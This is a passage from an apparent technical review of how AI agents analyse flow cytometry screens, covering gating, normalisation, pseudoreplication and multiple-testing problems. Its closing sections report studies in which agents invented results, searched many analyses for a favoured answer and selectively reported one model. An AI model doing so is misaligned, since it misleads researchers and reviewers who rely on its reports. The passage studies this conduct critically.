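Using a single boundary for every well still requires choosing where to put it. *Navigating the Landscape of Cytometry-Based Single-Cell Proteomics*, a 2026 review, describes the line between positive and negative as often arbitrary. The choice can substantially change the reported effect.

Suppose brightness on a log scale follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the control wells. The drug shifts the distribution up by 0.3 and changes nothing else. Three analysts place the gate at 1, 2 and 3.

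| Gate | Control cells above it | Treated cells above it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 | 8.3 points |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.0 | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.35% | 2.6 | 0.2 points |

All three analysts used the same cells and none made a mistake, yet one reports an increase of about half and another reports more than a doubling. The ratio rises as the gate moves higher because the tail of a normal distribution falls off at an increasing rate, so the same small shift makes a bigger relative difference further out. The difference in percentage points shrinks as the gate rises, so ranking the gates by that difference would reverse their order.

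A high gate also leaves very few cells to count. Robin's wells had to yield at least 4,000 events. If 4,000 events passed the earlier gates, a cut-off at 3 would leave about 5 positive cells in a control well and 14 in a treated one, and a few stray events would change that ratio considerably. The median avoids this problem because it moves by 0.3 whatever the cut-off for positive cells, but it still depends on the gates for debris, doublets and dead cells.

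*Bridging the Divide between Manual Gating and Bioinformatics* (2009) calls a result robust if small changes don't alter it. By that standard, the direction of the effect in this example is robust, but its size isn't.

### Unequal errors in treated and control wells

Every gate is imperfect, but a comparison that uses one can still be valid. That depends mostly on whether the gate's errors are the same on both sides.

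Dead cells stain brightly. Suppose that 10% of live cells are truly positive, with or without the drug, and that the viability gate lets through 20% of dead cells, all of which read as positive. In a control well with 950 live and 50 dead cells, 95 live cells and 10 dead ones count as positive out of the 960 that pass the gate, which is 10.9%. If the drug kills no cells, the treated wells also give 10.9% and the ratio is 1, as it should be.

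Now suppose that the drug is toxic and leaves 700 live and 300 dead cells. The same gate lets through 60 dead cells, which together with the 70 live positives make 130 positives out of 760 cells, or 17.1%. The drug appears to raise the share of positive cells by more than half, although it has no effect on the live ones. The gate was identical in every well, so the false effect came from the difference in the number of dead cells.

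An error that is equal in both wells is less serious, because it shrinks a real effect but doesn't create a false one. If the drug raised the share of positive cells from 10% to 15% and each well had 50 dead cells counted as positive, the analyst would find 10.9% and 15.9%, a ratio of 1.45 instead of 1.5.

Some drugs are fluorescent. If a drug adds 100 units to the reading of every treated cell and the control median is 200, the treated median becomes 300, a fold change of 1.5 even if the drug had no biological effect. The analyst can't detect this from the vehicle control, and needs cells that received the drug but no beads or stain. The drug's fluorescence can also spill into the channel for dead cells. Healthy treated cells then look dead and the viability gate discards them, leaving the cells that took up the least drug.

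An agent that checks its gates on control wells alone will miss both problems. The gate really is correct there.

### How much people disagree

One analyst's 1.75 was an uncertain standard for Finch because cytometrists often disagree about gates. Several studies have measured by how much.

Szarzynski, von Werz and colleagues (2026), in *Automated cytotoxicity assessment of natural killer cells by flow cytometry*, had three researchers gate the same files from an experiment that mixed immune cells with cancer cells and measured what share of the cancer cells died. All three found the same rise and fall over time, but their values for the same samples differed by up to 20%. In a statistical model, the person doing the gating accounted for 20.74% of the total variance. That figure may be low because the team left out samples with very little killing and samples whose replicates differed widely,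 and gating probably varies more in those. It is also based on only three people.

Disagreement over identical files can't be biological, but biological changes can complicate comparisons over time. Gosling and colleagues avoided this problem by using preserved blood, whose composition can't change. Three experts first gated eight major cell types in the traditional way, on plots of two channels at a time. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (1 is perfect), was 0.742. It rose to 0.969 when they drew gates on a map made by PaCMAP, an algorithm that reduces all the channels to two dimensions and places similar cells together. The share of cells assigned to the wrong population fell from 0.37% to 0.22%, judged against gates that one expert had drawn on another PaCMAP map.

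PaCMAP starts from random positions, which the team did not fix, but all three experts worked from the same map at each time point. The 0.969 therefore measures how well the experts agreed when given the same map. It does not include any variation from recomputing the map, which an agent copying this method might do in every run. The maps also failed to separate the finer cell types cleanly, so the team went back to ordinary two-channel gates for those.

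People who gate the same data disagree most about certain cell types. In the *ConvexGating* study, seven people gated blood samples from five healthy donors, stained for 27 markers. They largely agreed on which events were debris and on the common cell types. They labelled dendritic cells and two kinds of monocyte so inconsistently that a typical cell had the equivalent of two or more competing labels. These populations are rare or have no clear gap separating them from neighbouring ones.

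The order of the gates matters too. People usually gate T cells first, and any monocytes that fall inside that gate are left out of the monocyte count. Errors also carry over from each gate to the next. If five gates in a row each lose 5% of the right cells, only 77% of them remain after the last. Finak and colleagues traced several disagreements in the nine-laboratory study to small differences of this kind, in gates that were each reasonable on their own.

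The same paper cites an earlier exercise in which 15 institutions tested identical samples with identical reagents. The results still varied between laboratories by 17% to 44% of the mean. Most of the variation came from gating, even though experts did the gating.

### Automated against manual gating

The Human ImmunoPhenotyping Consortium ran the nine-laboratory study to find out how much of this variation it could remove. Each laboratory received the same dried antibodies in ready-made plates and the same frozen cells from three donors. Each gated its own data, and then a central team gated the data from all nine. Central gating reduced the variation between laboratories for nearly all cell types, and to less than 10% of the mean for the large, obvious populations.

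The consortium then tried software. In FlowCAP, a series of open contests between gating programs, the best programs had already been judged accurate enough for reliable use. Finak and colleagues took the two best performers from a FlowCAP pilot, OpenCyto and flowDensity, and compared them with the central team. The programs showed little or no bias for most populations, and their results varied about as much as the central team's. They did less well where a marker didn't separate cells clearly, such as IgD on B cells. The automated gates leading to one rare type of B cell looked more reasonable than the human ones. Gating took about 45 minutes once the templates existed, but setting them up took much longer.

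Software was also more consistent in other comparisons. In *Automated identification of leukocyte subsets improves standardization of database-guided expert-supervised diagnostic orientation*, a study by EuroFlow, a European network for leukaemia diagnosis, seven experts analysed 26 files by hand and with software that compares each cell with a reference database. Results varied considerably less with the software, both between experts and when the same expert repeated the analysis. Le Lann and colleagues trained their software on manually drawn gates, and its results agreed very well with manual analysis of 300 patients. They had to train the first gate, on forward and side scatter, separately for each instrument because the signals differed so much. Chen, Ionita and colleagues, in *Automated cytometric gating with human-level performance using bivariate segmentation*, also identify the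 early gates as the hard ones.

Consistency doesn't prove accuracy, as the cell-killing study shows. Szarzynski and colleagues compared each of their three researchers, and their automated method, with the average of the other three raters. The researchers were off by −5.67, −6.25 and +12.37 percentage points, and the software by −0.45. But biases calculated this way must add up to zero, so one person's high readings push the other scores down. A rater near the middle, as the software was, looks unbiased whether or not its readings are right. The developers had also chosen the software's settings by searching many combinations for the best performer, apparently on the same data.

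Ekdahl and colleagues found a better test, because some of their donors had given blood more than once. A person's immune cell counts should be fairly similar from one visit to the next, and good gating should preserve that similarity. Across each of three antibody panels, repeat results from AliGater's gates matched as well as or better than those from an expert's gates, though the expert sometimes did better on individual cell types. The team used the software on 40,095 files. They grouped small images of the gates to find files where a gate had failed, adjusted the settings for those files, and finally had people inspect all of the images.

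A gating method can also score well on average but perform poorly on the cells that matter. The ConvexGating software works out a series of gates to isolate each cluster of cells. Its developers measured precision, the share of gated cells that belong to the target, and recall, the share of the target that the gates capture. Precision was 0.95 or more for most cell types. For one rare group of dendritic cells, it was at least 0.99, but the combined score for precision and recall (F1) was only 0.49 to 0.65, which implies that the gates captured only about a third to a half of these cells. That suits someone who wants a pure sample to grow or sequence, but someone testing whether a drug changes the number of dendritic cells would get a serious undercount. The undercount might also differ between treated and untreated samples if the drug alters the cells' markers.

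### Tests of language models

There is much less evidence about language models that set the gates themselves. The Robin experiment compared Finch with a single analyst on an easy assay. Scripps AI Enablement cites a 2026 study in which a language model performed as well as pathologists, but that model wrote diagnostic reports from cytometry data and did not read the files.

Reading the files may be harder for agents than it sounds. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) reports a high failure rate at the data-preparation step. Several models made many repeated attempts at that step and fewer in the later steps, where the task was clearer. Particle physics files differ from FCS files, but in both cases the code has to find the right columns before anything else can work.

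An agent that draws polygons also has to read the plot correctly. In *Illusion of competence*, Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on microscope images of blood cells and found that they gave confident but inaccurate explanations. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are far behind those of late 2026, and naming a cell in a photograph is a different task from placing a boundary on a scatter plot. The study is a reason to check an agent's description of its gates against the plot, but it is weak evidence of how well a current model would gate.

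An agent can gate with OpenCyto or a mixture model instead of by eye, which makes its boundaries as repeatable as those of any other user with the same settings. It still takes judgement to choose the method and settings, and to notice when the method has failed on a particular file. Researchers who use language models in cytometry may still leave that judgement to people. Gosling and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 help to structure and review their analysis scripts, but they did not let it analyse or interpret the data, and human experts drew the gates.

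## Background subtraction, normalisation and significance tests

After gating, each well yields one number, such as the median brightness of its live single cells. The agent must then decide what to subtract from that number, what to divide it by, and how many independent measurements it has. These choices can change the result as much as gating can, even though they look more mechanical because nobody has to study a plot to make them.

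### Subtracting the background

Cells glow a little even without beads, and the no-bead wells measure that background. Suppose the vehicle wells read 1,000, the drug wells 1,750 and the no-bead wells 885. The ratio of the raw readings is 1,750 / 1,000 = 1.75. An agent that subtracts the background first gets

(1,750 − 885) / (1,000 − 885) = 865 / 115 ≈ 7.5

The drug wells are 750 units brighter than the vehicle wells in both calculations. Subtracting the background does not change that difference, but it reduces the vehicle signal it is compared with from 1,000 to 115.

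This is only an illustration, chosen to give the two figures from the first Robin preprint, and it does not explain them. The preprint described the background as minimal, but in this illustration it makes up nearly nine-tenths of the control signal.

The net ratio is the better estimate of how much more bead signal the treated cells carry, provided the background is the same in every well. But it becomes very unstable when the control is barely brighter than the background. In the table, the vehicle wells stay at 1,000 and the drug wells at 1,750, and only the background reading changes.

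| Background | Net control | Net treated | Net fold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 865 | 135 | 885 | 6.6 |
| 885 | 115 | 865 | 7.5 |
| 905 | 95 | 845 | 8.9 |
| 950 | 50 | 800 | 16 |
| 1,010 | −10 | 740 | −74 |

An error of about 2% in the background moves the fold change from 7.5 to 6.6 or 8.9. In the last row, the no-bead wells happened to read slightly higher than the vehicle wells, so the ratio is meaningless. A person would probably stop at that point, but code that replaces every value below 1 with 1, a common way to avoid dividing by zero, would report a 740-fold increase. A reader can catch this only if the agent reports all three readings along with the ratio.

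The scale also affects the fold change. On the arcsinh scale with a cofactor of 150, the raw readings of 1,000 and 1,750 become 2.60 and 3.15. An agent that divides 3.15 by 2.60 without first converting them back reports a fold change of 1.21 instead of 1.75.

### Plate effects and the vehicle control

A large screen uses several plates, and their readings differ for reasons unrelated to the drugs. One plate may wait longer before the cytometer reads it, or receive a thicker suspension of beads. Suppose the vehicle wells on plate 1 average 1,000 and the drug A wells 1,500. On plate 2, the vehicle wells average 1,400 and the drug B wells 1,680. Drug B looks stronger on the raw readings, but dividing each drug's average by the vehicle average on the same plate gives 1.5 for drug A and 1.2 for drug B.

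The agent should divide if the plate effect multiplies every reading, as a stronger laser would. If plate 2 instead has an extra 400 units of background in every well, the agent should subtract them. If it divided by the vehicle reading without subtracting first, a drug that adds 500 units to a vehicle reading of 1,000 would have a ratio of 1.5 on plate 1 (1,500/1,000) but 1.36 on plate 2 (1,900/1,400).

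The vehicle mean also has error. If a plate has three vehicle wells and readings vary by about 15% from well to well, the standard error of their mean is about 9%. A vehicle mean that is 9% too low makes every drug on the plate look about 10% stronger.

Code can easily fail to account for this error. After scaling, the vehicle mean is exactly 1 on every plate, so an agent may test whether the drug wells differ from 1, as if 1 were a known constant. With equal numbers of drug and vehicle wells, this makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4. Scaling cannot separate the drug's effect from the plate's if all the vehicle wells are on one plate and all the drug wells are on another.

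### Normalising only when the data seem to need it

The prompt included an instruction for Finch to normalise if it found differences between the plates, but a few control wells can't reliably show whether plates differ. Suppose two plates differ by 20%, and each has three vehicle wells that vary by 15%. A t-test on those six wells would detect the difference only about one time in four. The rest of the time, the agent would conclude that the plates match and leave the 20% error in place.

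The rule can also do harm when the plates are the same. Sometimes the vehicle wells on two identical plates will differ significantly by chance, and the agent will scale, copying that chance difference onto every drug well. The final p-value does not account for this, because the usual formulas assume that the analyst would have done the same calculation whatever the data looked like.

It is safer for people to choose the correction before anyone sees the readings. They can scale every plate to its vehicle wells, or give the statistical model a term for the plate:

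log(reading) = plate + drug + noise

The model estimates the plate differences along with the drug effects, so the p-value reflects the uncertainty in the correction. It needs some treatments, usually at least the vehicle, to appear on every plate.

### Reference genes and size factors

In quantitative PCR, one tube may contain more starting material than another, so analysts compare the gene of interest with a reference gene that they expect to stay constant. Each cycle roughly doubles the DNA, so a sample that crosses the detection threshold one cycle earlier started with about twice as much DNA.

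Suppose the gene of interest crosses the threshold at cycle 24 in control cells and 23 in treated cells, while the reference gene crosses at 18 in both. The gap between the two genes shrinks from 6 cycles to 5, which indicates a twofold increase in the activity of the gene of interest. If the drug also halves the activity of the reference gene, that gene crosses at 19 in the treated cells. The gap there is then 4 cycles, and the same calculation gives a fourfold increase.

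In RNA sequencing, DESeq2 calculates a size factor for each sample. It divides each gene's count by that gene's typical count across all the samples, then takes the median of these ratios. If the median is 1.3, it divides every count in that sample by 1.3. This works when most genes don't respond to the treatment. If a drug reduces the activity of nearly every gene, the size factor removes most of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The software gives no warning, because a sample with lower gene activity and a sample with fewer reads produce similar count tables.

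### What counts as a replicate

A significance test compares the difference between two groups with the variation among their replicates, so the result depends on what the agent counts as a replicate. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) defines the sample size as the number of times that the pairing of a treated thing with its treatment is independently repeated. By that definition, the replicate in a drug screen is the well rather than the cell.

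Treating cells as replicates is a form of pseudoreplication. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) defines this as having more data points than genuine replicates and analysing every data point as if it were independent.

Cells from the same well resemble one another slightly, and the intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance that lies between wells. The design effect then shows how much information the resemblance costs:

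design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Here m is the number of cells per well. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where people from one household or village also resemble one another. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models, applies the same reasoning to repeated answers from one model.

With 4,000 cells per well and a within-well correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 3,999 × 0.01, or about 41. Three wells therefore carry about as much information as 12,000 / 41 = 293 independent cells. At this correlation, a single well can never carry more information than 100 independent cells, however many cells the cytometer records.

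### False significance from counting cells

Suppose three vehicle wells have mean brightnesses of 950, 1,000 and 1,050, and three drug wells have 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100. The drug wells are 5% brighter on average, but the groups overlap. A t-test on the six wells gives p = 0.29, which is little evidence of an effect.

Now an agent runs the same test on the 24,000 individual cells. Their standard deviation is large, about 500, but there are so many of them that the standard error falls to about 6.5. The difference of 50 units is nearly eight standard errors, and p is about 10⁻¹⁴. The gates, files and averages are the same in both analyses.

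Such errors would be common. With a design effect of 41, the cell-level standard error is too small by a factor of about 6.4, the square root of 41. If a laboratory repeatedly used this test to compare vehicle with vehicle, with many cells per well, about 76% of the comparisons would be significant at the 0.05 level instead of 5%.

Pseudoreplication is common. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) reports pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and suspected pseudoreplication in another 36% that gave too little detail. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò later surveyed animal experiments in which the parents were treated and the offspring measured. They chose this design because regulators give clear guidance on what to count. Even so, only 22% of the studies replicated the right unit, and 46% had pseudoreplication.

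In single-cell work, which is close to cytometry, analysts have commonly run t-tests or rank tests on individual cells. According to *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*, this can push the share of false discoveries far above the intended level. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* shows in several datasets that cells from the same person are correlated. It also notes that papers evaluating single-cell software had simulated cells as independent, so their tests could not reveal the problem. A language model has presumably learned from a lot of code that tests cells as if they were independent.

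The simplest remedy is to reduce each well to one number and test those numbers. An alternative is a mixed model, which estimates the variation between wells and between cells separately. An agent may also try cluster-robust standard errors, which widen the error bars to allow for grouped data, but these are too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives the usual minimum as about 50 groups, and a comparison of three wells with three wells has only six.

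Rank tests have a different limit. There are only 20 ways to divide six wells into two groups of three, so the smallest two-sided p-value the Mann–Whitney test can give is 2/20, or 0.10. The result can't reach 0.05 even if every drug well is far brighter than every vehicle well. An agent that meets this limit might switch to comparing individual cells instead of wells, which will nearly always produce a small p-value.

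### Several wells from one donor

Wells can be pseudoreplicates too. Suppose a laboratory takes cells from three blood donors and sets up four vehicle wells and four drug wells for each. The drug raises the signal by 500 units in the first donor's cells, 200 in the second's and 50 in the third's, and wells from the same donor agree almost perfectly. If the agent pairs the wells and counts 12 replicates, p is about 0.001, but if it first averages each donor's wells and counts three replicates, p is 0.20.

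The number of independent replicates depends on the claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to Lazic and colleagues, discusses an experiment in which each mouse receives treatment A twice and treatment B twice, which Lazic and colleagues had counted as four independent measurements per mouse. The reply objects that measurements from the same mouse share its genes, age and surroundings, so counting them as independent can raise the false-positive rate when the claim is about mice in general. Similarly, 12 pairs of wells can show that the drug works on these three people's cells, but a claim about patients has only three replicates. With one donor, adding more wells cannot show whether the drug would work in anyone else.

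All the ARPE-19 wells in a screen contain the same cell line, so they are reasonable replicates for a claim about that batch of cells on that day. Showing that an effect is repeatable requires new batches on other days. An FCS file seldom records which wells shared a donor or a batch, so an agent needs to get that information from the well map.

### Dunnett's test and multiple comparisons

Testing ten drugs gives chance ten opportunities to produce a false positive. If none of the drugs works and the ten tests are independent, the probability that at least one has p < 0.05 is

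1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

When a screen compares ten drugs with the same vehicle wells, the comparisons are not independent. If the vehicle wells happen to read low, all ten drugs look stronger. With many replicates and equal groups, the probability of at least one false positive is about 29%, lower than the 40% for independent tests, but the false positives tend to occur together. If the vehicle mean falls two standard errors below its true value, each ineffective drug has about a 22% chance of appearing significant, and on average two of the ten will. An agent that finds several hits on one plate could easily take them as support for one another, although one low set of control wells may have produced them all.

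Dunnett's test, which Finch's prompt recommended, suits this design. For each drug it calculates

t = (drug mean − vehicle mean) / (s × √(1/n + 1/n₀))

where n is the number of drug wells, n₀ is the number of vehicle wells, and s is the standard deviation within groups, estimated from all the groups together. This is close to an ordinary t-test. The difference is in the threshold, which Dunnett's test sets so that the chance of any false positive across the whole family is 5%, allowing for the shared control. With ten drugs and many replicates, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 2.72. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests and ignores the shared control, puts it slightly higher, at 2.81.

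Every comparison depends on the vehicle wells, so there should be more of them than wells for any one drug. A common rule is to multiply the number of wells per drug by the square root of the number of drugs. With ten drugs and three wells each, that gives nine or ten vehicle wells.

The test assumes that the replicates are independent and roughly normally distributed, and that every group has the same spread. Bright wells often vary more than dim ones, and taking logarithms usually reduces this problem. A toxic drug whose wells give erratic readings causes more trouble, because it inflates s and can hide the effects of the other drugs.

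Dunnett's test can't correct a wrong count of replicates. If an agent enters individual cells as replicates, the test will raise the threshold for ten comparisons, but a difference of eight standard errors will still pass easily. The test also corrects only for the comparisons the agent includes, and the agent may have tried other tests and left them out. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents reported p < 0.05 in nearly every analysis of data with no real effect.

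### Asking a language model which test to use

Chatbots do very well at choosing a statistical test when the question resembles a textbook exercise. Shukla, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Explanatory Quality of Large Language Models*, gave 20 short scenarios to the free versions of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six named the right test every time. However, five experts had written the scenarios to avoid ambiguity, and the chatbots saw no data. A score of 20 out of 20 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

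Chatbots were less accurate on published studies. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Selecting Appropriate Statistical Tests*, Paolella and Tadinada (2026) asked four chatbots what test they would use for the main aim of each of 40 medical papers, and compared the answers with the methods the papers had used. Grok and Microsoft Copilot each matched 34 of the 40, Gemini 32 and ChatGPT 30. All four did worst on systematic reviews, with five or six matches out of ten. The researchers asked each question once, and a single reviewer scored most of the answers.

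A match in that study means that the chatbot agreed with the published analysis, which may have been wrong. Researchers often count the wrong replicates, so a chatbot could score well by repeating that mistake. Naming the right test would not prevent it, because a t-test that suits the six wells would be badly misleading if run on the 24,000 cells.

### Running the test on real data

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks in which an agent has to choose a statistical test and run it. Each task supplies a question, a dataset and a description of the variables, mostly from published work in economics and biology or from biostatistics teaching material. The researchers ran a reference analysis for each task, and experts checked it. The hard tasks involve methods whose assumptions need careful checking, or data that the researchers deliberately spoiled,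 for example with outliers.

The team scored the answers in two ways. The looser score requires only the right decision about whether p is below 0.05. The stricter one also requires a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.03, for instance, any p-value from about 0.008 to 0.05 passes.

| Model | Right decision, easy | Close p-value, easy | Right decision, hard | Close p-value, hard |
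|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

A coin toss would get half of the decisions right, so 58.3% on the hard tasks is a poor result. The last row shows results for a much smaller model that the team trained specifically on hypothesis tests. It did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, but it too produced a p-value close to the correct one only a third of the time.

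The strict score probably exaggerates the failures, because some datasets have more than one reasonable analysis and P-Bench has only one reference analysis per dataset. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better. P-Bench does not test corrections for multiple comparisons, so it can't show whether an agent would use Dunnett's test without a hint.

In one cancer dataset, GPT-5.4 noted a few extreme points in its commentary but still ran an ordinary linear regression. Those points produced a highly significant association, which disappeared in a rank-based test. A reviewer who read only the commentary might have assumed that the agent had dealt with the outliers.

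Miao and colleagues examined 213 failures by the smallest version of their own AI model. Of these, 78 came from errors in setting up the statistical model or design, and 65 from mishandling flawed data. They found no case in which the set-up was right and only the p-value was wrong.

Results from single-cell RNA sequencing fit this pattern. *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 394 problems from real workflows. The models averaged 70.4% on normalisation, where the agent often needs only to find the right function. They averaged 27.0% on differential expression, which means identifying genes whose activity differs between groups of cells, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 41.4%. However, the differential expression score also depends on skills other than statistics. In one problem, the agent must first sort connective-tissue cells from a tumour into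 subgroups and find the right one, so it can fail before it runs any test.

### How much the prompt settles

Agents do better when people have already made the important choices. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked agents whether activating certain neurons changed how long a fly's feet stay on the ground. The agents had to use the Mann–Whitney test to compare ten genetic lines of flies with one control line. The first version of the prompt did not define what counted as a sample, and agents pooled the data in different ways, some of them valid.

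After the team added the definition, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 got every comparison right in all six trials, while two set-ups with GPT-5.4 got an average of 73% and 93% of the lines right. So these agents could run the test well, but people had chosen the test and decided what to count. The result is encouraging for a laboratory that writes those decisions into its prompt, but it is little evidence of how an agent would perform if it had to work out the replicates itself.

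*ChatGPT for Univariate Statistics* also found that wording affected accuracy when it compared three levels of prompt for simple analyses. The most basic prompts gave poor accuracy. Intermediate prompts did much better, and advanced prompts, which also suggested a test, did about as well as the intermediate ones. Describing the data may therefore help more than naming a test.

An agent's benchmark score can depend on how the questions are worded as well as on its skill. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) examines questions from BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks for agents. Some questions specify the multiple-testing correction, which leaves little room for different answers. Others ask for the number of significant results before any correction and leave other choices open. An agent marked wrong on one of these may have made a reasonable choice that differs from the one used for the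 answer key.

When agents follow a published method, statistical errors seem to cause few of their failures. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), agents failed to reproduce 420 claims from 20 papers. Missing data accounted for 212 of these failures. Agents made errors of statistical inference in three, departed from the reported method or comparison in 25, and analysed the wrong group of people in 13. But the papers had already described an analysis, so the agents had fewer choices to make than they would with new data.

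### Mistakes in otherwise clean code

Agents that choose their own methods have made some basic mistakes. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), a reviewer found that a system called Data Science Agent had run 159 tests at p < 0.05 without correcting for multiple testing. Even if none of the associations were real, about eight tests would be expected to come out significant.

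Other cases are less clear. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether better blades pass inspection at least 3% more often. It ran a one-sided test, which counts evidence in one direction only, and reported p = 0.006; a two-sided test would have given 0.012. The paper treats this as a statistical error that the automated checks missed, but many statisticians would accept a one-sided test for a claim that specifies a direction. Here the result is significant at the 0.05 level either way. If the one-sided value had been 0.03, the two-sided value would have been 0.06, and the choice of test would have determined whether the result was significant.

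An agent can also go wrong by being too careful. In *VERITAS* (2026), agents analysed brain-tumour scans to see whether a mutation was linked to the volume of tumour that takes up contrast dye. Without adjustment, this link was one of the strongest effects in the dataset. In four runs, the agents adjusted for tumour grade as a possible confounder, the effect vanished, and they reached the wrong verdict. Adjustment helps when an outside factor influences both things under study, but it can erase a real effect when the factor is part of how one influences the other.

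The same thing could happen in a drug screen. Suppose a drug makes cells swallow more beads partly by making the cells larger. An agent might adjust for forward scatter because cell size affects brightness. This would remove the part of the drug's effect that comes from larger cells, and the agent might then report that the drug does nothing.

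## Many defensible analyses of one dataset, and what repeated runs can show

If four gates, three normalisations and three tests are all reasonable, an analyst can analyse the same files in 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways. The test doesn't affect the fold change, so these analyses give 12 fold changes and 36 p-values. Three more choices with two options each, such as mean or median, raise the number of analyses to 288. The final report usually contains only one of these analyses, and its readers can't tell what results the others would have given.

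Two analysts may choose different steps for equally good reasons, unrelated to the result, and so get different results without intending to. An analyst may also look at several results and report the one they prefer. If 36 results were independent and normally distributed, the largest would lie about 2.1 standard deviations above the average, while one picked at random would be typical.

Selection also invalidates p-values. Suppose a drug has no effect and an analyst tries all 36 analyses. The analyses use the same wells, so their test statistics are correlated. If the correlation between every pair is 0.8, the chance that at least one analysis gives p < 0.05 is about 27%, instead of the 5% for a single analysis.

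*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) explains that a p-value can be invalid even when the analyst ran only one test, if they chose that test after seeing the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. An agent looks at the data at almost every step, so its p-values can be invalid for this reason even when nobody wants a particular answer.

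### One dataset, many human teams

Researchers first measured the variation by giving the same data to many human teams. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found significant evidence of bias, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

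In 2022, Breznau and colleagues published the results of 73 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. According to Balaji and colleagues, the choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variance, so no one could have predicted a team's result from even a careful list of its methods.

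The teams' prior beliefs seemed to have little to do with their results in either project. But a 2026 reanalysis of the immigration data by Borjas and Breznau found that researchers on each side of the debate tended to report results that suited their views. Other projects found similar disagreement among teams in brain imaging and finance. Such projects are rare because each takes months or years to organise.

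### One dataset, many agents

Agents have made such experiments easy to run. Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 runs from four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The datasets were the referee data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and a long-running US election survey. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and chose the rest of the analysis itself. Another AI agent then read the full transcript of every run and rejected about a third of them, for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. The runs that passed still disagreed, and in the survey data some found a positive effect while others found a negative one.

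Results can vary between runs even when the instructions are identical. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found this with the same prompt and settings, although its models had only one attempt at writing code and could not revise it. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) is closer to laboratory work because its agents had to load and reanalyse neuroscience data. The grade changed by at least one step between runs on more than 20% of subtasks, and by three steps on about 5%, which is the difference between matching the reference answer and being wrong. Most errors appeared in only some runs, but the agents consistently failed a few tasks.

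Review by other agents doesn't eliminate the spread in results either. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents repeated a many-analyst study from finance and disagreed over largely the same choices as human researchers. Some of the spread remained after AI peer review. When the agents converged, they seemed to be imitating examples they had seen rather than judging which analysis was better.

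### Prompts that ask for a result

That variation arose without anyone asking for a particular answer. Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt, from a sceptical version to one that told the agent to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means. Between these two prompts, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points in the election survey and 66 in the randomised trial. The AI auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most insistent prompt and 23% under the neutral one. These rejections narrowed the gap in support but did not eliminate it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

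The widest gap came from the only randomised experiment of the three. A drug screen is also a designed experiment, but its design would not stop an agent from searching for a gate that makes the drug look good.

Agents may not even need to be told to search. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short statement of belief and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, then reported one. The study covered four questions, with 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs. One question, whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index, used laboratory measurements.

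On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real link. Opposing agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged over the next nine rounds and diverged further when the agents chose what to report.

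Reviewers would have struggled to notice this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. They saw summaries about as detailed as a published paper, without the 99 models each agent had left out.

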